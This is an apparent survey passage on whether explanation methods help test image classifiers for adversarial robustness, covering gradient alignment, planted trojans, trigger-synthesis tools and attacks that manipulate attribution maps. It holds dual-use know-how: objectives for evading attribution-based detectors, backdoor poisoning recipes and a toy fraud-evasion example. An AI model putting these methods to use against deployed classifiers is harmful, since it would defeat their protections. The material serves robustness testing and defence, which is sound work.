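Researchers noticed around 2018 that the gradients of adversarially trained image classifiers look different from those of ordinary ones. An ordinary classifier's gradient looks like noise, while a robust classifier's gradient often shows the outline of the object. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, offered an explanation. They define the alignment of an input x with the gradient g as

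α(x) = |x·g| / ‖g‖₂

For a linear classifier without a constant term, the score is x·g, so α(x) is exactly the L2 robustness radius. With a constant term b, the radius becomes |x·g + b| / ‖g‖₂, and all that remains is an inequality:

robustness radius ≤ α(x) + |b| / ‖g‖₂

For the flagged payment, the alignment is 2/2.598 = 0.770 and the radius is 0.577. The gap can be much larger, because alignment depends on how the features are coded. If the average amount were coded as 1 instead of 0, this payment's amount would be 2, and the constant term would become −2.5 to keep the model the same. The alignment would double to 1.54, while the radius would stay at 0.577.

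The argument partly carries over to ReLU networks. If such a network has no constant terms, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies every score by the same number, so each score again equals x·g, where g is now the gradient of that score at x. The alignment computed with the gradient of the gap between the top two classes' scores then equals the straight-line estimate of the radius, where the second class is the one that estimate puts nearest. Constant terms add an error, as in the linear case. Using the gradient of the top class alone, as most explanations do, adds another error, which grows with the angle between the two gradients.

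The alignment and these two errors together set an upper limit on the estimated radius, so if all three are small, the estimated radius must be small too. High alignment does not guarantee a large estimated radius.

Etmann and colleagues tested the theory on networks made more robust by penalising large gradients during training. They trained 16 networks on handwritten digits and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs at several penalty strengths. As median robustness increased, median alignment rose steadily on the photographs but levelled off after an initial rise on the digits. For individual images, alignment and estimated robustness correlated strongly on the digits but showed no visible correlation on the photographs. Alignment could therefore be used to compare the robustness of ImageNet models trained by this one method, but not to identify which photographs were easiest to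 attack.

A simpler quantity, the margin divided by the gradient norm, did better than alignment. On both datasets, it correlated closely, image by image, with the distance found by the Carlini-Wagner attack. It takes one gradient per class, so a tester who wants a score that needs little computation has little reason to use alignment instead, although gradient masking can make both unreliable.

### Does training for meaningful gradients make a model robust?

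Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found recognisable gradients under randomized smoothing as well as adversarial training. This makes it less likely that adversarial training produces robustness and recognisable gradients as two separate effects.

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) reversed the question in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* They trained classifiers only on unaltered images and added a penalty on the angle between the gradient for each class and a target direction. The best targets came from a diffusion model, a generative model that can estimate how to change an image to make it look more like a given class. The researchers then tested the classifiers with AutoAttack. The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

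| Training | No attack | L2, 0.5 | L2, 1.0 | L∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient targets from diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 30.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 18.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 25.3% | 37.6% |

Training for aligned gradients clearly made the network more robust, and a heavier penalty produced both more recognisable gradients and more robustness. It is less clear that the meaning of the gradients caused the improvement. A target that pointed towards one arbitrary training image of each class still gave 46.6% accuracy under attacks with the smaller L2 budget. This target varies smoothly from image to image, so the penalty may work partly by making the network smoother. A vision transformer trained with this target or either of two other simple ones had at most 0.21% accuracy under L∞ attacks.

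Ganz and colleagues judged alignment by eye, which a tester can't easily turn into a ranking. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) measured it in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* They compared each classifier's gradient with a diffusion model's estimate of the direction in which images become more probable, using a standard measure of how similar two images look to people. The classifiers were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with several methods and many strengths of robust training. Similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level, then fell.

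They explain this by separating two kinds of change to an image. Some changes produce other realistic images, but most produce images that would never occur in the data. Moderate robust training makes a classifier less sensitive to the unrealistic changes and leaves its sensitivity to realistic ones about the same. The gradient then points mostly towards realistic changes, which people recognise. Stronger robust training also makes the classifier less sensitive to realistic changes, and its accuracy drops sharply.

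Two models on opposite sides of the peak can therefore have the same alignment and very different robustness. Their accuracy on unaltered images may reveal which side each is on. Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for very small random noise, a gradient lies along realistic directions exactly to the degree that the model is less sensitive to unrealistic changes than to changes overall. Both of these quantities are ratios, and they can't give a robustness radius because they would be the same for a classifier ten times as sensitive in every direction.

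### Do gradients highlight the features a model uses?

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli developed a test called DiffROAR. It ranks each image's pixels by gradient size, then makes two datasets, one with only the top k% of pixels and the other with only the bottom k%. The test then trains a new model on each dataset, and DiffROAR is the first model's accuracy minus the second's. A positive value means pixels with large gradients carry more information about the class.

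For adversarially trained models, DiffROAR was consistently positive and increased with the budget used in training. Results for ordinary models varied. The values were positive for a small network that read house numbers, but for one that classified clothing, ranking pixels by gradient was no better than ranking them at random. For ordinary ResNets on two sets of photographs, the values were negative whenever k was below 40%, so the pixels with the largest gradients were less informative than those with the smallest.

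The researchers then built images in which they knew which half mattered. Each contained a handwritten digit in one half and a meaningless pattern in the other, with the digit at the top or bottom at random. Ordinary networks classified 99.99% of the images correctly, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their decisions. Yet the networks' gradients highlighted both halves. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images.

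Such a gradient misleads someone who wants to know why the network chose its answer, but a tester can use it, because a nonzero gradient in the meaningless half means that small changes there move the score. Their simplified dataset lets us calculate how much this helps an attacker. Each input has ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1, which gives the class, and the rest are zero. A linear model that adds up the first five has a margin of 1 and a gradient with an L1 norm of 5, so its L∞ radius is 0.2. The attacker gains from changing all five positions, although only one holds the signal. No linear model can have a larger radius on every input, but a nonlinear one could reach 0.5. A small network that the researchers trained to withstand changes of up to 0.35 per number had gradients that highlighted only the position with the signal.

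Here the more robust model has the more concentrated gradient, whereas Melis and colleagues found more robustness where attributions were more even. The difference in budgets can explain these opposite results, as the two detectors with equal margins show.

DiffROAR would be a poor replacement for an attack even if it ranked models perfectly, because it requires training two new models for every value of k. Shah and colleagues also averaged over five runs.

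### Counterfactual training

Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, used counterfactual explanations to train models, then measured robustness with ordinary attacks. During training, their method repeatedly picks examples and searches by gradient descent for counterfactuals in another class. It uses the results in two ways:

- It compares finished counterfactuals with real examples of the target class and penalises the model if the two are easy to tell apart.
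- It takes an unfinished counterfactual from early in the search, while every feature is still within a small budget of its original value, and trains the model to keep the original label. This is a form of adversarial training.

The researchers tested the method on four synthetic datasets, four tabular datasets and handwritten digits. On the tabular data and the digits, the models withstood the fast gradient sign method and 40-step PGD much better than conventionally trained networks, some of which fell to almost zero accuracy under L∞ perturbations of at most 0.1. The researchers did not aim to beat the best robust training methods, and these attacks are weaker than AutoAttack.

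Versions with only one of the two penalties help separate their effects. The comparison with real examples made models more robust even without the adversarial penalty, which suggests that training for realistic counterfactuals helps. Using both penalties worked most consistently.

Realistic counterfactuals do not necessarily indicate a robust model. On the Adult census dataset, robustness improved, but one of the two measures of realism improved by only 0.19%, with a standard error of 1.05. The distance to a counterfactual would also have been a confusing guide. A larger distance is supposed to indicate more robustness, but when the researchers protected a feature such as age, their training made counterfactuals 18% closer on average in L1 distance, and 66% closer on the GMSC credit dataset. These distances came from a search with frozen features, so they are not robustness radii.

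### Attributions on inputs that someone has already attacked

Attributions can also change sharply when an attacker alters the input. In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) computed attributions by occluding one pixel at a time and found that the scores vary more across an adversarial image than across a normal one. Their detector flags an image if the middle half of its scores spans more than a threshold.

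This worked for adversarial images near the decision boundary but poorly for those the model misclassified with high confidence. Yang and colleagues therefore added attributions for units in the network's middle layers, where signs of uncertainty remained. They trained the combined detector on 1,000 adversarial images and the 1,000 original images.

*PASA* (Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues, 2024) sets its detection thresholds using only normal inputs. It adds random noise to an input and measures how much the model's raw scores and integrated gradients change. Noise changes the scores of adversarial images more than those of normal images on handwritten digits, but the reverse is true on complex photographs. PASA beat other detectors that train without adversarial examples by an average of 14% on CIFAR-10 and 35% on ImageNet, measured by the area under the ROC curve, which summarises how well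 a detector separates adversarial inputs from normal ones.

Both methods judge single inputs. They can help to protect a deployed model, but they can't rank models before anyone has produced an attack.

An attacker who knows about the detector can also try to keep the explanation unchanged. If φ(x) is the attribution, the attacker can search within the budget for the δ that maximises

L(x + δ, y) − λ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖

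An attacker can search for a perturbation using an objective that rewards a wrong decision and penalises a change in the attribution. This is harder than an ordinary attack because the same small perturbation has to meet both goals, but an image has thousands of pixels to adjust. Bhusal and colleagues tried attacks on both of PASA's signals and report that these took more computation and that detection remained competitive. Their result covers only the attacks they tried, so a tester would have to repeat the exercise with a stronger one. A low alarm rate may only mean that the attacker optimised the perturbation to preserve the explanation.

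### Ranking candidate models

These scores can help a developer shortlist models that share an architecture, a dataset and a training method. Etmann and colleagues found that median alignment rose with median robustness in roughly that setting. A score may also identify an undefended model among defended ones, as the brittle-score did, but there is little evidence that scores can make finer distinctions.

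Another difficulty, which better measurement would not remove, is that the robustness ranking of models can change with the attack's norm and budget. In the experiments of Ganz and colleagues, the network adversarially trained under L2 was the most robust of the four at an L2 budget of 0.5 but third at a budget of 1.0. Under L∞ attacks, the network adversarially trained under L∞ ranked first. An explanation score that ignores the norm and budget gives the same ranking in all three cases, so it must be wrong in at least two of them.

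Even if evenness, alignment and the brittle-score ranked models correctly by robustness, they would not show whether the best model is robust enough. Unlike a successful attack or a certified bound, they put no limit on the robustness radius. A developer could also improve any of them without making the model more robust, for example by training directly for even attributions or by rescaling the output.

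Before using a score to screen models, a team can attack a small sample from across the range of scores, using the budget from its threat model. If the score ranks these models correctly by robustness, and does so better than the margin divided by the gradient norm, the team can use it to decide which of the remaining models to attack first. The team should still attack a few models that scored badly, because otherwise it would never notice a robust model that the score had ranked too low.

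## Do explanations help people find the weaknesses an attacker would use?

The fraud detector has four features, so a tester can check every one. A photograph can contain almost any object, texture or watermark, so nobody can list in advance which ones might change a classifier's decision. Explanations have led people to unsuspected weaknesses of this kind, but mostly when the weakness was already visible in the images they were examining. In controlled studies, people often missed flaws that researchers had planted.

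### The tag that meant "horse"

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers trained on the same 9,963 photographs: a neural network and a model that used an older technique called Fisher vectors. Both recognised horses accurately. The researchers computed attributions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score backwards through the model and divides it among the pixels. The neural network's attributions were highest on the horse and rider. For some images, the older model's attributions were highest in the lower left corner, where a small tag gave the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

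They then checked this by editing images. Removing the tag made the older model much less likely to output "horse", while the neural network's output hardly changed. Adding the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, an attack that requires only an image editor, changed the older model's output from "car" to "horse".

The model's accuracy had not revealed the problem, because the tag helped it on the test images too. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that test data often contain the same misleading correlations as the training data. Researchers call models that rely on such correlations Clever Hans predictors, after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading the questioner's face (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

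Looking at thousands of attribution maps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed SpRAy, which sorts the maps into clusters for a person to inspect. It sorted the older model's maps for horse images into four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding scenery, tags in portrait photographs, and tags in landscape photographs. It also exposed a flaw in the neural network, which partly recognised aeroplanes by the padding added to make images square. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue sky. The researchers had missed this flaw when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand.

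SpRAy was less dependable when Delzer and Bender tested it on small datasets in which very few images broke the misleading correlation. It had trouble with this imbalance and with complex features.

### Triggers missing from the data

The tag was in the photographs, so an attribution could point to it. Suppose instead that the fraud detector has a fifth feature t, the number of gift-wrapped items, and that its score includes the extra term

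−4 · max(0, t − 2)

No payment on record has more than one gift-wrapped item, so this term and its gradient are zero for every recorded payment. Integrated gradients, SHAP and occlusion also give t an attribution of zero if their baselines come from the records, because they never evaluate the model with t above 1. Yet a fraudster who orders three gift-wrapped items lowers the flagged payment's score from 1.5 to −2.5.

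The same applies to an image classifier that answers "cicada" whenever a photograph contains a fork. If the tester has no photographs of forks, the attributions can only highlight other things. A gradient may hint at an absent feature if the model already responds to small changes in it, as with account age. But an image gradient shows how the score responds to each pixel, and a tester could hardly identify a fork from that.

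### Twelve planted flaws

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark for this problem in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, then tested whether explainability tools could help people identify the triggers.

The researchers planted three types of trigger in the network. A patch is a small picture pasted into the image. A style trigger redraws the whole image in the look of some material, such as jellybeans. A natural feature is an ordinary object already in the photograph. The researchers trained the network for two more passes over the data. For each patch or style, they added the trigger and a wrong label to about one image in 3,000. For each natural feature, they relabelled about one image in 1,500. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

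| Trigger | Type | Works on | Wrong answer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Patch | Any image | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | Patch | Any image | Albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star | Patch | Wallets | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Red wolves | Goose | 92.0% |
| Jaguar | Style | Any image | Vizsla (a dog) | 98.1% |
| Elephant skin | Style | Any image | Ice cream | 100% |
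| Jellybeans | Style | Piggy banks | Ruler | 96.0% |
| Wood grain | Style | Ladles | Capuchin monkey | 82.0% |
| Fork | Natural feature | Any image | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Apple | Natural feature | Any image | Bucket | 38.7% |
| Sandwich | Natural feature | Any image | Mobile phone | 37.2% |
| Donut | Natural feature | Any image | Spoonbill | 42.8% |

Casper and colleagues first ran attribution methods on images that already contained a patch trigger, an advantage a real tester would lack. They tested 16 methods on 100 images, using the ResNet-50 and a second network with the same patches planted. For each image, they measured the correlation between the attribution map and a map of the patch's true position. As a control, they used an edge detector, which marks outlines in the image without using the network.

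Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods, including LIME and the plain gradient, beat it by a modest margin on average, but integrated gradients and KernelSHAP did not.

Occlusion probably did well because covering the patch comes close to undoing the attack. The patch was also a single block, about 8% of the image, which suits a method that covers one region at a time. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion has trouble with very small features, very large ones and combinations. The scoring may slightly underrate the other methods. If the network relied mainly on the smiley's eyes, a map that marked only the eyes would correlate poorly with the whole patch but could still help a tester.

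### Synthesising the trigger

Feature synthesis creates an input that produces a chosen output, so the tester doesn't need an example of the trigger. For a patch p and a target class t, the search can take the form

maximise over p: E[ log P_t(x with p pasted in) ] − λR(p)

P_t is the probability the model gives to the target class. E averages over many images x and over random positions and distortions of the patch, so that the patch works in general. The penalty R(p) discourages patterns that people cannot interpret, such as fine noise. The search is essentially a direct attack, and people then look at the result.

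Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods:

- TABOR, built to recover planted triggers, looks for a small region and a pattern to put there.
- Four versions of feature visualisation create an image that strongly activates one neuron, either the output for the target class or a neuron inside the network.
- Adversarial patches optimise the pixels of the patch directly.
- Robust feature-level adversaries adjust the internal values of an image generator, so that the patch looks more like an object.

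They added two methods of their own. One retrains the generator to produce a range of patches, and the other, SNAFUE, searches for real photographs.

A survey of 1,000 people compared the nine methods. Each person saw ten images per trojan from one method, or images from all nine, and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method helped people choose correctly more than half the time across the 12 trojans. The most successful were SNAFUE, the two generator methods and one version of feature visualisation applied to the target class's output. TABOR and two other versions of feature visualisation gave no convincing sign of success. Showing people images from all nine methods worked best overall, though the difference was not statistically significant. No method generally worked for the style triggers.

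A real tester's task is harder because there are no eight options to choose from. The search also needs a target class, which the researchers supplied. Someone who didn't know that the fork trojan leads to "cicada" might have to repeat the search for all 1,000 classes. As Casper and colleagues acknowledge, the options can also make a tool look more useful than it is, because an image that is mostly noise may happen to resemble the right answer more than the wrong ones.

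### Searching for natural triggers with SNAFUE

Synthetic patches are often hard to describe, and it may be unclear whether a patch works because of the object people see in it or because of a hidden pattern. SNAFUE (search for natural adversarial features using embeddings) uses synthetic patches to find photographs with a similar effect on the model.

1. It creates ten synthetic patches that push images towards the target class.
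2. It runs these patches and about 265,000 real images through the network and records the activations in the layer before the output.
3. It takes the 300 real images whose activations are most similar to those of the synthetic patches, leaving out any image for which the target class is already among the network's ten most likely answers.
4. It pastes each of the 300 into 50 test images and keeps the ten that raise the target class's probability most.

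One search found that pasting a cat into an image of a photocopier could make the network classify the photocopier as a printer. Another found that the presence of young children made the network classify tandem bicycles as tricycles, probably because of a bias in the training photographs.

Casper and colleagues ran 5,000 of these searches on a ResNet-18, always between classes that the network tended to confuse. Of the 50,000 real images that SNAFUE chose, 6.9% changed the network's decision to the target class at least half the time, compared with 10.4% of patches cut from photographs of the target class itself.

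Unrelated classes were much harder to confuse. In 100 searches for ways to make clothing look like traffic-related objects, only one of 1,000 chosen images worked at least half the time.

SNAFUE is still partly limited by the available data, because it cannot find an object that is missing from its collection of real images. But these images need no labels and can come from anywhere, so a large collection is fairly easy to assemble. Even when the researchers added the four patch triggers to the collection, SNAFUE ranked the right one in its top ten in only two cases.

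### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on a contest that used the same network. The first challenge was to beat the best earlier result, in which people had identified the trigger 49% of the time. Yun and colleagues set a new record with an improved version of the generator method. The second challenge was to find four secret natural-feature triggers by any means. The table shows how often each trigger worked and which entries identified it.

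| Secret trigger | Wrong answer | Success rate | SNAFUE | Prototype Generation | FEUD | TextCAVs | Yun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | Lawn mower | 24.2% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carrot | Drum | 32.2% | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chair | Coho salmon | 17.6% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Potted plant | Punching bag | 40.0% | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These results are impressive because four of the five entries found the chair trigger, even though it worked less than a fifth of the time.

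Unlike the other entries, which create images, TextCAVs tests words. It converts a word such as "carrot" into a direction in the network's internal activations, then measures how fast the target class's score rises as the activations move in that direction. Like the gradient, this measures sensitivity, but to a concept instead of a pixel. A tester can try any word without collecting photographs.

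Both entries that found all four triggers, TextCAVs and the one by Yun and colleagues, compared the altered network with a clean one, which a tester may not have. TextCAVs ranked words by how much more sensitive the altered network was to them than an ordinary ImageNet network was. If a weakness arose by itself during training, there may be no clean version, because a second network trained on the same photographs would probably have learned the same shortcut.

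Style triggers remained hard to find. The competition's organisers suggest that current tools may be poor at showing them, or that people may be unable to recognise them from the images.

### Can people spot a flaw without a hint?

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help when nobody tells the tester what to look for. They trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a misleading signal to one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

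To confirm that a model relied on the signal, they added it to images the model had put in other classes and counted how many switched to the class associated with the signal. They called a model defective if more than 85% switched, and sound if fewer than 10% did for every signal and class. The percentage that switched is also the success rate of an attack that adds the signal. Once a tester suspects a tag, pasting it into other images is a more direct test than an attribution.

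Attributions usually highlighted the tag when it was in the image, but they also tended to do so for sound models that ignored it. They were much less useful for the blur, even when the researchers knew it was there.

The researchers also showed 200 people explanations of sound and defective dog classifiers. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and some had been warned about possible misleading signals. The table gives the median ratings.

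| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV (sensitivity to chosen concepts) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the defective models' median rating from 4 to 3, so people became less confident in the models but did not clearly reject them. Only people who had been warned and saw TCAV's results clearly rejected them. With TCAV, the tester must name the concepts to check, which is easier after a hint. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal misleading signals the tester does not know about.

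Unlike TCAV and SmoothGrad, a counterfactual shows what a changed image would look like. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) tested counterfactuals on a network that distinguishes two invented animals. The animals differ in leg position, but the researchers had also biased the images so that colour and shape helped predict which animal was shown. Participants judged whether each of five attributes mattered to the network. One group saw counterfactuals, another saw concepts that software had extracted from the network, and a third saw only a grid of images sorted by the network's score. The table gives the share of correct answers from the 192 people whose responses the researchers kept.

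| Explanation | Overall | Legs | Colour | Shape | Background | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | 84.5% | 100% | 82.3% | 90.3% | 79.0% | 71.0% |
| Sorted images | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 93.0% | 95.8% | 70.4% |
| Concepts | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% | 32.2% |

Counterfactuals helped people notice the colour bias, which was hard to see in the sorted images. But they also changed the background very slightly, and some people took this as a sign that the background mattered. Overall, the difference between counterfactuals and sorted images was not statistically significant. Sorted images take almost no effort to produce, so a team should check that a more elaborate explanation does better.

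People who saw the concepts did worse than random guessing. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis on explaining vision models, similarly found that uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting a classifier's decisions.

The study also defined a correct answer differently from how an attacker would. It counted posture as irrelevant because changing it did not push the score in a consistent direction, but an attacker who can choose a different change for each image doesn't need one. Changing how far the animal's body was bent flipped 3.6% of the network's decisions, almost as many as changing the shape (3.9%).

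### Automating the search

Newer tools leave less of the interpretation to people. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) presents a method that extracts the sound segments that best explain a classifier's decisions. Audio-language models then describe the segments, and a language model looks for recurring concepts. In the researchers' tests, the method reliably exposed shortcuts, such as using laughter to predict applause. It works on existing recordings, so it can only find sounds that are in them.

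*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model agent that proposes a feature a classifier might rely on, then generates or edits images to check. When the agent reaches a conclusion, a second model writes descriptions of new images with and without the feature. If the classifier's scores for these images do not differ as predicted, the agent revises its conclusion and tries again.

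Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 models with 18 kinds of planted dependency, and it did better when it checked its own conclusions. It also found dependencies that nobody had planted. CLIP, a widely used image model, recognised teachers partly by the classroom behind them. YOLOv8, an object detector trained for self-driving cars, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. This is worrying even without an attacker, because the detector may miss people who cross the road elsewhere.

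*DEXTER* (2025) also generates images, using a diffusion model, and describes the results in words. For one network's "dog sled" class, none of the five most important features included a sled.

### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Planted flaws are probably easier to find than natural weaknesses. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, compared the two in traffic-sign classifiers. The planted triggers were small shapes on the sign and worked almost every time. The researchers then optimised patches of a similar size against both clean and altered models. Some of the patches rediscovered a planted trigger. The others succeeded at most 80% of the time, and did about equally well on clean and altered models. Reese and colleagues call the planted triggers "effectively a different class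 of attack".

*Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) found a similar gap. For each of eight altered classifiers, the researchers built a trigger that worked every time. When they added such triggers to test images, two clean classifiers still got more than half of the images right.

A tool that misses planted triggers that work nearly 100% of the time is therefore unlikely to find weaker natural ones. But finding the planted triggers doesn't show that it would find the natural ones. The natural-feature trojans are a better test in this respect, because they worked only 18% to 43% of the time.

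Natural weaknesses can also look like planted ones. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) describes a search for physical objects that make a network misidentify a person. At one setting, the search flagged 94% of the networks with planted weaknesses, but also half of the clean ones. The researchers interpret these false alarms as accidental weaknesses. Such an alarm is useful to a tester looking for any way to fool the network, if the object actually changes the network's decision.

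Reese and colleagues also measured natural weaknesses without using explanations. For images of one class, they compared the model's error rate when some attribute was present with its error rate when the attribute was absent:

P(error | attribute present, class y) − P(error | attribute absent, class y)

A large difference suggests that an attacker could cause errors by changing the attribute. The report gives the hypothetical example of a military base that builds a football pitch so that a classifier of aerial images mistakes the base for a school. In a test on satellite images, the error rate for military facilities varied strongly with the hour of day. The hour may not have directly caused this, since the method assumes that the attributes are independent, and the time of a satellite image could depend on the location. The method also covers only attributes recorded for each image, so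 it would miss the football pitch unless the data listed football pitches.

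## When does the explanation itself mislead the tester?

A tester who acts on an attribution assumes it would look much the same if the input were slightly different or the software ran again, but it may change in either case. Some of this instability comes from the model, which is worth knowing about, and some comes from the tool.

### Different maps for the same prediction

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, gave the early demonstration. They turned an attack like PGD on the explanation instead of the decision. If φ(x) is the attribution and D measures how much two attributions differ, the attack looks for the δ that maximises

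D(φ(x), φ(x + δ)), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and the same predicted class

One version of the attack lowers the scores of the pixels that originally scored highest. Another shifts the highest attributions towards a region the attacker has chosen. In a photograph of a trailer truck, it moved them to a cloud above the truck, and the network still classified the image as "trailer truck". Of the three attribution methods tested on 512 ImageNet photographs, integrated gradients was the hardest to manipulate, but its maps changed too.

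During development the tester chooses the inputs, so anyone is unlikely to be altering them deliberately to distort the explanation. Random changes are more worrying for a tester. In a control experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues randomly shifted every pixel up or down by 8 on the 0–255 scale. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for each of the three mapping methods.

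Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the whole explanation map. For instance, they altered a picture of a dog until its explanation matched that of a cat. They did this with 100 images for each of six explanation methods. Every image kept its classification, and the network's outputs typically changed by about 0.001.

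### Corners in the decision surface

A model with two features shows how this can happen. Suppose a detector flags a payment only if two warning signals both exceed 0.5, with the score

f(x) = min(x₁, x₂) − 0.5

The table compares two nearly identical payments, using a baseline of (0, 0).

| Payment | Score | Gradient | Integrated gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.01) | 0.5 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
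| (1.01, 1) | 0.5 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The score depends on whichever signal is lower. Moving each signal by 0.01 switches which one is lower, so all the attribution shifts from one to the other while the score stays the same. SHAP attributions do not jump here because they are also calculated using the scores when either signal is missing.

A zero gradient can hide an attack. Suppose the fraudster controls only the second signal and the payment is (1, 1.01). The gradient for that signal is zero, so the straight-line formula gives an infinite robustness radius. But lowering the signal by slightly more than 0.51 gets the payment through.

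All the inputs that score 0.5 lie on an L-shaped line with its corner at (1, 1). The gradient is perpendicular to this line, so it turns by 90 degrees at the corner. In a ReLU network, surfaces of equal score are made of many flat pieces that meet at corners like this one. A linear model has no such corners, and its gradient is the same everywhere.

Dombrowski and colleagues made the argument precise for networks with rounded corners. They replaced each ReLU with the softplus function, (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βt)), which bends more gently the smaller β is. Let n be the gradient scaled to length 1, and let p and q be two nearby inputs with the same score. If the gradient never gets too close to zero between them, then

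‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, q) ≤ βC · d(p, q)

where λ is the largest curvature of the surface in that neighbourhood, d is the distance measured along the surface, and C depends on the network's weights. A small β therefore limits how far the explanation can turn. The distance along a crumpled surface can also be much longer than the straight line between two inputs, so even inputs that look the same can have very different gradients.

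"Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame" proposes computing explanations on a softened copy of the network, in which the smooth softplus function replaces each ReLU, while leaving the real network unchanged. In the example, min(x₁, x₂) equals x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). With softplus at β = 1, the gradients for the two payments are (0.5025, 0.4975) and (0.4975, 0.5025), so both signals now appear in both explanations. On manipulated photographs, softening restored a map close to the original, and attacks aimed at the softened explanations were less effective. Softening needs one backward pass, while SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, typically needs 10 to 50.

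But the softened gradient describes a different function from the real model. At (2, 1), it gives the first signal a slope of 0.27, although the fraudster could lower that signal by as much as 1 without changing the real model's score. The tester still has to measure the radius on the real model.

Ghorbani and colleagues say that their attack does not show that attribution methods are broken. The gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original and perturbed inputs, and that sensitivity has changed between them. A map that flips is therefore a useful sign to the tester that the model has more than one weak direction nearby. The tester can compute gradients at several points within the perturbation budget instead of relying on the one at the original input.

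### Do the usual measures exaggerate the problem?

Most studies of instability count how many of the k highest-ranked pixels stay in the top k. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024) object in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* that this treats a shift of one pixel as a complete miss. They found that random noise can look as damaging by this measure as a deliberate attack on the explanation.

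Their alternative draws a small square window around each top pixel in one map and counts how many of the other map's top pixels fall inside any window, so near misses count as matches. For handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, integrated gradients kept about 40% of its top pixels after an attack when measured by the usual count, but over 90% when measured with windows of 3 × 3 pixels. They also suggest spreading out the top pixels by skipping the neighbours of each pixel already chosen. The table gives their results for random noise on ImageNet photographs with an ordinary ResNet-50.

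| Attribution method | Same pixels | Within a 7 × 7 window | Window and spread-out pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The objection is sound, but the new scores overstate how stable the explanations are. Two sets of 1,000 pixels scattered at random over a 224 × 224 image would share about 2% of their pixels. With 7 × 7 windows, they would score about 0.62, because the windows would cover most of the image. Real maps are more clustered, which lowers the baseline score expected by chance, but without that baseline, it is hard to tell how much of the 0.71 reflects stability. Kamath and colleagues also tried an attack aimed directly at their measure. It was weaker than the original attack, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the maps are stable.

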